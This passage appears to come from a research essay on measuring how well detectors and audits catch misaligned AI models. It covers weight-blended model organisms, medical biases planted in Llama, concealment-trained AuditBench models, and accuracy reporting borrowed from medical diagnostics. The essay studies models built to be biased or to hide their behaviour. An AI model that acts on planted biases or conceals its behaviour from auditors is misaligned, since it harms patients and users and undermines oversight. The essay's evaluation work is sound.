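To test how a detector performs on mild cases, researchers need models at many levels of severity. They can vary the share of bad training data, as the OpenAI team did, but each level requires a new training run. Severity also doesn't rise evenly with the share of bad data. With insecure code, even a 75% share caused only mild misalignment, so researchers would need to train most of their models with that share or more.

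A cheaper method is to blend a trained model with the original. Wang, Bau and Wallace (2026), in *How to Train Your Model Organism*, use this formula, where q is between 0 and 1:

blended weights = (1 − q) × original weights + q × trained weights

Setting q = 0 gives the original model, and q = 1 gives the fully trained one. If the training only added an adapter, researchers multiply the adapter's contribution by q, so they can make any number of intermediate models from one training run.

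Wang, Bau and Wallace developed the method to make model organisms behave more like ordinary models, not to produce graded cases. They planted biases in Llama 3.1 8B, including a tendency to choose aggressive treatment for young patients. The fully trained model chose it on 72% of the relevant test questions. Blends with q of 0.8 or more chose it about as often, on 74% to 76%. The rate fell below the researchers' threshold of 60% only when q was 0.6 or less. The original model's rate was about 30%, presumably because aggressive treatment is sometimes the right answer.

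So q does not measure severity, and researchers have to measure the behaviour of every blend. They also need enough questions to tell neighbouring blends apart. Each test set had 50 questions. With one answer to each question, a rate of 74% has a standard error of about 6 percentage points.

The bias stays the same from q = 1 to q = 0.8, so this range could be useful for checking a detector. Besides planting the bias, training reduced the model's medical accuracy to 82% of the original's and made its written reasoning easier to tell apart from the original's. Blending reverses these side effects, and accuracy recovered to 97% at the lowest values of q. If a detector's reading falls as q drops from 1 to 0.8, the detector is probably responding to something other than the bias.

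A detector reading that rises smoothly with q is weak evidence that the detector works. The toxic persona reading measures how far a model's internal activity has moved from the original's, and blending directly shrinks the change in the weights, so the reading would tend to fall as q falls even if it were barely related to behaviour. A better test would compare models that have the same measured severity but come from different methods, such as a blend and a model trained on mixed data. If the detector flags one much more often than the other, it is sensitive to how researchers made the model.

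Wang, Bau and Wallace audited 163 models with planted medical biases, using a tool that translates a model's internal activity into words. The tool revealed more about racial bias in models that had kept more of their medical accuracy. It revealed less about gender bias in models that had kept more of their conversational ability. These are only correlations, but they suggest that the side effects of planting a bias can make an audit easier or harder.

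A graded set also needs controls that went through similar training on harmless data. Otherwise a detector could succeed by recognizing any fine-tuned model. The set should include harmless lookalikes, such as the role-play in the probe tests. Researchers should measure severity with a judge that was not used to train the detector.

### What planted misalignment leaves out

Even a careful graded set of deliberately misaligned models may not represent misalignment that arises unintentionally. Vetter and colleagues searched a million web documents for those that most strongly activated the features behind emergent misalignment, and found many stories about villains and domination. Fine-tuning models on these human-written documents did not reliably make them misaligned, but fine-tuning them on questions and answers that a language model had written from the same content did. The format or machine-written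 style of synthetic data may therefore contribute to the misalignment, and a detector developed on models trained with such data may partly be detecting that format or style.

OpenAI's experiments also gave different results with human-written data than with synthetic data. When Wang and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o on human-written code, mathematics and general answers, misaligned answers appeared mainly when the model was becoming incoherent. Among sufficiently coherent versions, the misalignment score stayed below 1%. The version of GPT-4o without safety training started at 7%. Harmless human data raised its score as much as threefold, but the bad answers mostly stayed in the same few areas. A model from a graded set based on bad advice could have the same score but misbehave across a much broader range of areas.

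Planted behaviours can also leave accidental clues. In the first version of AuditBench, a bug in the data for the stronger concealment training taught some models to invent the user's next message. Sheshadri and colleagues found this in about a fifth of the audit transcripts they sampled, and all but five of the 2,240 affected transcripts came from models with that training. A detector could have identified many of these models from the invented messages without finding the planted behaviour. The researchers corrected the data and retrained the models. They also warn that narrow fine-tuning changes only a small part of a model's internal activity. This may make planted behaviours easier to find than ones that develop gradually during ordinary training.

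Researchers decide how many mild and severe models to build for a graded set, so the set can't show how common each level of severity is among the models people use. Researchers can still use it to estimate the chance of a flag at each level. Sensitivity and specificity depend on both. A collection of models that other people trained for their own purposes, like the 213 that Yoshida and colleagues downloaded, could show how common each level is.

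## Reporting accuracy without forcing a yes or no

Researchers who have tested a detector on models with different severities of misalignment can publish the results at each severity, use an accuracy measure that needs no cutoff between aligned and misaligned, or leave borderline cases undecided. These options avoid reducing the results to one sensitivity and one specificity. If researchers need a single cutoff, medical reporting guidelines describe what to publish with it.

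### Flag rates at each severity

The most informative option is for researchers to publish how many models they tested at each severity and how many of those the detector flagged. Readers can then choose their own severity cutoff for the condition and estimate the detector's accuracy on their own mix of models.

Suppose a developer with 200 models wants to use the detector from the five-band example, which flags 2%, 10%, 40%, 80% and 90% of the models in bands 0 to 4. The developer estimates that 150 of the models are in band 0, 40 in band 1, 8 in band 2 and 2 in band 3, and counts band 2 and above as misaligned. The detector should flag about 5 of the 10 misaligned models and 7 of the 190 aligned ones, for a sensitivity of 48% and a specificity of 96%. About 41% of the flags would be correct. With the same cutoff, 80% of the flags were correct among the original 1,000 models, so relying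 on that figure alone would lead the developer to expect nearly twice the actual share of correct flags.

A flag rate is less certain when its band contains few models. The 90% for band 4 comes from 27 of 30 models, so the true rate could easily be anywhere from 74% to 97%. The 2% for band 0 comes from 10 of 500, which gives a narrower range of about 1% to 4%. If evaluators measure severity from too few answers, they will also put some models in the wrong band, which makes the flag rates of neighbouring bands look more alike than they are.

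Readers can apply the published rates to other models only if severity is the main thing that affects the chance of a flag. In AuditBench, audit success depended heavily on how the researchers had trained the model, and the deception probes flagged most answers in some kinds of harmless role-play. Researchers should therefore report separate rates for each behaviour and training method, and for harmless lookalikes. This takes many models, because even with 50 in a band and a true flag rate of 40%, the standard error is 7 percentage points. The effort makes most sense for a detector that many people will use on different models.

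### A score that needs no condition cutoff

People who want a single number for comparing two detectors usually use the area under the ROC curve (AUC). The curve plots sensitivity against the false alarm rate as the test cutoff moves. *The Meaning and Use of the Area under a Receiver Operating Characteristic (ROC) Curve* explains the area as the probability that a randomly chosen sick person gets a more suspicious rating than a randomly chosen healthy one. Calculating the AUC doesn't require choosing a test cutoff, but it still requires a condition cutoff to separate the sick from the healthy.

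That decision can change the result considerably. Pathologists grade liver scarring, or fibrosis, from F0 (none) to F4 (cirrhosis). *Factors That Could Impact on Liver Fibrosis Staging by Transient Elastography* cites a study in which the AUC of one blood test ranged from 0.67 to 0.98, depending on the definition of "advanced fibrosis". The lowest value came from comparing just F2 patients with F1 patients.

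In 2005 and 2006, the biostatistician Nancy Obuchowski published accuracy measures for graded reference standards. For a continuous one, the measure is the probability that the more severe of two cases gets the higher test reading. Researchers compare every possible pair of models:

score = (correctly ordered pairs + ½ × tied pairs) / all pairs

A pair is tied if the two models have the same severity or the same reading. Chance would produce a score of 0.5, and a score of 1 means the detector put every pair in the right order. *Evaluating the diagnostic powers of variables and their linear combinations* (2011) applied the formula to simulated, normally distributed data. A correlation of 0.5 between test and severity gave a score of about 0.67, and a correlation of 0.75 gave about 0.77.

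Here is a small example with four models.

| Model | Misalignment rate | Detector reading |
|---|---|---|
| A | 1% | 0.2 |
| B | 4% | 0.5 |
| C | 9% | 0.4 |
| D | 20% | 0.9 |

The detector correctly orders every one of the six pairs except B and C, so its score is 5/6, or 0.83. If B and C had the same reading, the score would be 5.5/6, or 0.92. The AUC for the readings in the table depends on the condition cutoff. It is 0.75 if models above 5% count as misaligned, but 1 if the cutoff is 3% or 15%.

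Gneiting and Walz (2019), in *Receiver operating characteristic (ROC) movies, universal ROC (UROC) curves*, propose an animation that shows the ROC curve for every possible condition cutoff in turn. They summarize the curves with a weighted average of the AUCs, which gives more weight to cutoffs that divide the cases evenly. For the four models, this average is 0.90, which is higher than Obuchowski's score because confusing neighbours such as B and C lowers the average less than confusing A and D would. A report should therefore name the score it uses.

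Obuchowski's continuous formula works poorly when evaluators have sorted models into a few bands. In the five-band example, 34% of pairs are in the same band and count as ties, so even a detector that ordered all the other pairs correctly would score only 0.83. Obuchowski's version for ordered stages compares only cases in different stages. *Performance of Biomarkers FibroTest, ActiTest, SteatoTest, and NashTest* describes this version as a weighted average of the AUCs for every pair of stages.

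Researchers using this version also choose a penalty for each kind of misordered pair. *Diagnostic accuracy and clinical utility of a new noninvasive index*, a study of fatty liver, set the penalty at 0.5 for neighbouring stages and up to 1 for distant ones. *Obesity Modifies the Performance of Fibrosis Biomarkers in Nonalcoholic Fatty Liver Disease* used 0.25 for each stage of difference. A coin toss would misorder half of all neighbouring pairs, so it would score 0.75 on those pairs with the first penalty and 0.875 with the second. The new index in the first study scored 0.924. We can fairly compare that with the scores of five older indexes in the same study, which ranged from 0.811 to 0.879, but not with a score based on different penalties.

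All these scores measure how well a detector ranks models, which Gneiting and Walz call its potential predictive ability. They don't measure how well it works at the test cutoff people use. If the detector in the four-model example flagged every reading above 0.1, it would flag all four models and still score 0.83. In *Exploration of Analysis Methods for Diagnostic Imaging Tests*, Mallett, Halligan and colleagues (2014) compared the AUC with sensitivity and specificity for radiologists looking for polyps on scans. They found that the two approaches can give different results for the same radiologist.

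The case mix still affects the score when there is no condition cutoff. The same detector will score higher on a sample with widely spread severities, because the sample contains more pairs that are easy to rank. A detector may also rank mildly misaligned models well and severely misaligned ones badly, which a single score would not show. Cleveland Clinic's *ROC_CONTGOLD.FOR*, a program for calculating Obuchowski's score, can break the result down by severity range.

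A ranking score is most useful for choosing between detectors tested on the same models. Anyone who then uses the chosen detector to raise flags also needs its sensitivity and specificity at the cutoff they use.

### An undecided band

Evaluators can also decline to label the borderline models. In the five-band example, they could call bands 0 and 1 aligned, call bands 3 and 4 misaligned and leave band 2 undecided. Sensitivity would then be 83.0% and specificity 95.3%. Leaving out the difficult cases makes the detector look more accurate than it is, so the evaluators should also report the 150 undecided models.

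| Status | Models | Flagged | Share flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Misaligned | 100 | 83 | 83.0% |
| Undecided | 150 | 60 | 40.0% |
| Aligned | 750 | 35 | 4.7% |

Someone who investigates every flag will have to examine 178 models, and a third of them are in the undecided row.

Doctors often treat a middle range of test results as undecided. *Performance of Enhanced Liver Fibrosis test and comparison with transient elastography* describes using a high cutoff to rule fibrosis in and a low one to rule it out. Patients with readings in between need further investigation.

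Suppose evaluators use two test cutoffs on 1,000 models, 100 of which are misaligned.

| Detector reading | Misaligned models | Aligned models |
|---|---|---|
| High | 70 | 18 |
| In between | 20 | 180 |
| Low | 10 | 702 |

The reported accuracy depends on what the evaluators do with the 200 models in the middle row.

| Treatment of the middle row | Sensitivity | Specificity |
|---|---|---|
| Leave it out | 87.5% | 97.5% |
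| Count every model as correctly classified | 90% | 98% |
| Count every model as flagged | 90% | 78% |
| Count every model as unflagged | 70% | 98% |
| Use a second audit with 80% sensitivity and 90% specificity | 86% | 96% |

The obesity study counted its indeterminate results as correct, on the assumption that a biopsy would eventually settle each case with 100% accuracy. By that rule, a test that returned "undecided" for every patient would have perfect sensitivity and specificity. The last row of the table is more realistic because it includes the second audit's mistakes. The evaluators should also report that a fifth of the models need this audit, since that may be the main burden of the procedure.

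Using two cutoffs on a test works well when a better but slower test can be used for the doubtful cases. Cerullo and colleagues describe a similar sequence for blood clots, in which patients at moderate or high risk on the Wells score have a D-dimer blood test, and only those who test positive have an ultrasound scan. Without a better test, an undecided result only postpones the decision.

Sometimes evaluators are unsure of a model's label because their evidence is weak, even if the model is far from the condition cutoff. *Estimating Diagnostic Test Accuracy Using a “Fuzzy Gold Standard”* proposes methods that replace each case's yes-or-no label with a probability. For an AI model, this could be the probability that its true misalignment rate is above the condition cutoff, given the answers scored so far.

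### One cutoff, fixed beforehand

A company policy or a contract may require a single cutoff. Medical researchers have guidelines for reporting accuracy in this situation. The most widely used, *STARD 2015* (Bossuyt, Reitsma and colleagues, 2015), lists 30 items that every study of diagnostic accuracy should report. Under these guidelines, researchers should define and justify each cutoff for both the index test and the reference standard, and state whether they chose it in advance or after exploring the data.

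Choosing the test cutoff after seeing the readings can make a detector look better than it is. Suppose researchers have five misaligned models and set the cutoff at the lowest of their five readings. Sensitivity on those five is then 100%, however poor the detector is. But a sixth model from the same population has a one in six chance of giving the lowest reading, in which case the detector will miss it. The expected sensitivity on new models is therefore about 83%.

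The condition cutoff needs a reason too. *Standardised Transparent Orthopaedic Reporting and Modelling for AI (STORM‐AI)* (Oettl, Zsidai and colleagues, 2026) provides guidelines for AI research in orthopaedics. It tells researchers who divide a continuous outcome into categories to state and justify the cutoff, because dividing the outcome can lose information. One acceptable reason is that the cutoff matches the smallest improvement that matters to patients. For misalignment, the closest equivalent is the severity at which the developer would act differently.

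Researchers can also decide beforehand what result would count as good enough. Pigg, Nagendrababu and colleagues (2024), in *PRIDASE 2024 guidelines for reporting diagnostic accuracy studies in endodontics*, note that hypothesis tests in this field usually involve a predefined minimum acceptable sensitivity or specificity.

Even when a cutoff is well chosen, a report should also give results for nearby cutoffs. *Magnetic resonance elastography in staging liver fibrosis in non-alcoholic fatty liver disease* pooled data on 910 patients who had a scan that measures liver stiffness and reported the scan's accuracy for each possible definition of disease.

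| Lowest stage that counts as disease | Sensitivity | Specificity |
|---|---|---|
| F1 | 77% | 90% |
| F2 | 87% | 86% |
| F3 | 89% | 84% |
| F4 | 94% | 75% |

Sensitivity rises and specificity falls as the definition becomes stricter, as in the five-band example. Some of the change may come from the stiffness cutoff, which researchers often set differently for each stage. The specificity for F4 is also very uncertain (95% confidence interval 35% to 94%). A doctor who cares about F3 can still see how much the sensitivity and specificity would change if a colleague preferred F2.

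Several other STARD items have a direct counterpart in an audit of AI models.

| What STARD asks for | Counterpart for AI models |
|---|---|
| Severity of disease among the cases | Number of misaligned models at each severity |
| Other diagnoses among the non-cases | Harmless lookalikes, such as models that role-play or write crime fiction |
| Whether the people applying the reference standard knew the test results | Whether the people or LLM judges labelling the models saw the detector's readings |
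| Handling of indeterminate and missing results | Number of undecided models, refusals and incoherent answers, and what the evaluators did with them |
| Table of test results against the reference standard | Counts of flagged and unflagged models, by label or by severity |

Researchers do not always follow reporting guidelines. *Has the STARD statement improved the quality of reporting* examined 114 accuracy studies from the journal European Radiology in 2015 and 2019. Fewer than 20% explained how they handled indeterminate results, and fewer than 20% included the table of counts. Medical studies of AI have the same problem. *Artificial Intelligence Models for Pediatric Lung Sound Analysis* found that many studies gave too few figures for readers to reconstruct the table. An extension called STARD-AI now covers diagnostic tests that use AI. According to *Artificial Intelligence Reporting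 Guidelines in Dentomaxillofacial Radiology*, it adds items on where the data came from, how people labelled it and whether anyone evaluated the system on outside data.

### The case for a binary label

A developer has to decide whether to release a model, so someone has to set a cutoff. A yes-or-no label is also easier to communicate and enforce. For example, a customer's contract can require a misalignment rate of no more than 6% on a specified test, and the customer can check whether the developer has complied. A contract based on a set of graded results would leave more room to argue about what counts as a breach.

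A label also loses little information if few models are near the cutoff. If band 2 in the five-band example contained 10 models instead of 150, moving the condition cutoff from band 2 to band 3 would raise sensitivity from 79.1% to 83.0%, rather than from 57.2%, and would change specificity by less than half a percentage point. But anyone who relies on this argument has to show that few models fall in the middle. That was not true of the calibration set Nghiem and colleagues used, where most checkpoints had misalignment rates between 1% and 20%.

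These are good reasons to have a label, but a developer can still report the measurement behind it. Suppose 7% of a model's 600 answers are misaligned, with a 95% confidence interval of 5% to 9%. The developer can report those figures, label the model as above a 6% cutoff, and decide to release it with extra monitoring. Because the interval includes 6%, a new sample of answers could easily reverse the label, but the measured rate would probably change by only a point or two. If the monitoring improved, the developer could change the decision without changing the label, as the 2025 American guideline did when it changed the treatment rules for high blood pressure but not the definition of hypertension.

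Fanshawe and colleagues make a similar distinction for medical tests. They treat sensitivity and specificity as technical measures for comparing tests, whereas a decision about a patient depends on predictive values and on a threshold that reflects how much the patient values each possible outcome.

Researchers sometimes label cases by how they will be handled. *Diagnostic accuracy of a modified non-contrast O-RADS MRI scoring system*, a study of growths on or near the ovaries, counted borderline tumours as malignant because doctors manage the two similarly. This is sensible as long as that remains true, but if treatment for borderline tumours changed, the published accuracy would refer to an outdated grouping. A separate row for borderline tumours in the results would let readers regroup them.

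Defenders of binary labels might reply that most people will remember only the label, however carefully the developer reports the rest. The developer could address this by including the cutoff in the label. "Above 6% on the eight standard questions" is longer than "misaligned" but short enough for a headline or a contract.

### A checklist for an audit's claimed accuracy

Suppose an evaluator claims that an audit catches 95% of misaligned models. A reader can check the claim with these questions:

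1. What did the evaluator count as misaligned? Look for the behaviour, the scale and the condition cutoff, along with a reason for the cutoff.
2. When did the evaluator choose the condition cutoff and the test cutoff? If either choice came after the results, look for a test on new models.
3. How did the evaluator decide which models were truly misaligned? Check how many answers each label is based on, and whether the audit uses the same LLM judge or training data as the reference standard.
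4. What are the counts? If the 95% is 19 of 20 models, the true sensitivity could be as low as about 75%. Twenty checkpoints from one training run provide even less evidence than twenty separately trained models.
5. How severe were the misaligned models, and how close to the cutoff were the aligned ones? If the middle of the range is missing, expect worse results on ordinary models.
6. Did the aligned group include harmless lookalikes, and models that had gone through similar training on harmless data?
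7. What happened to undecided, missing and incoherent results? Recalculate the accuracy with all of them counted as errors to see the worst case.
8. How does the accuracy change at neighbouring condition cutoffs? If the report gives flag rates by severity, the reader can calculate this directly.
9. Which behaviours and training methods did the test include? An audit that finds flattery may still miss deception.
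10. How common is misalignment among the models that the reader wants to check? If it affects one model in a hundred, and the audit's sensitivity and specificity are both 95%, only about 16% of its flags will be correct.
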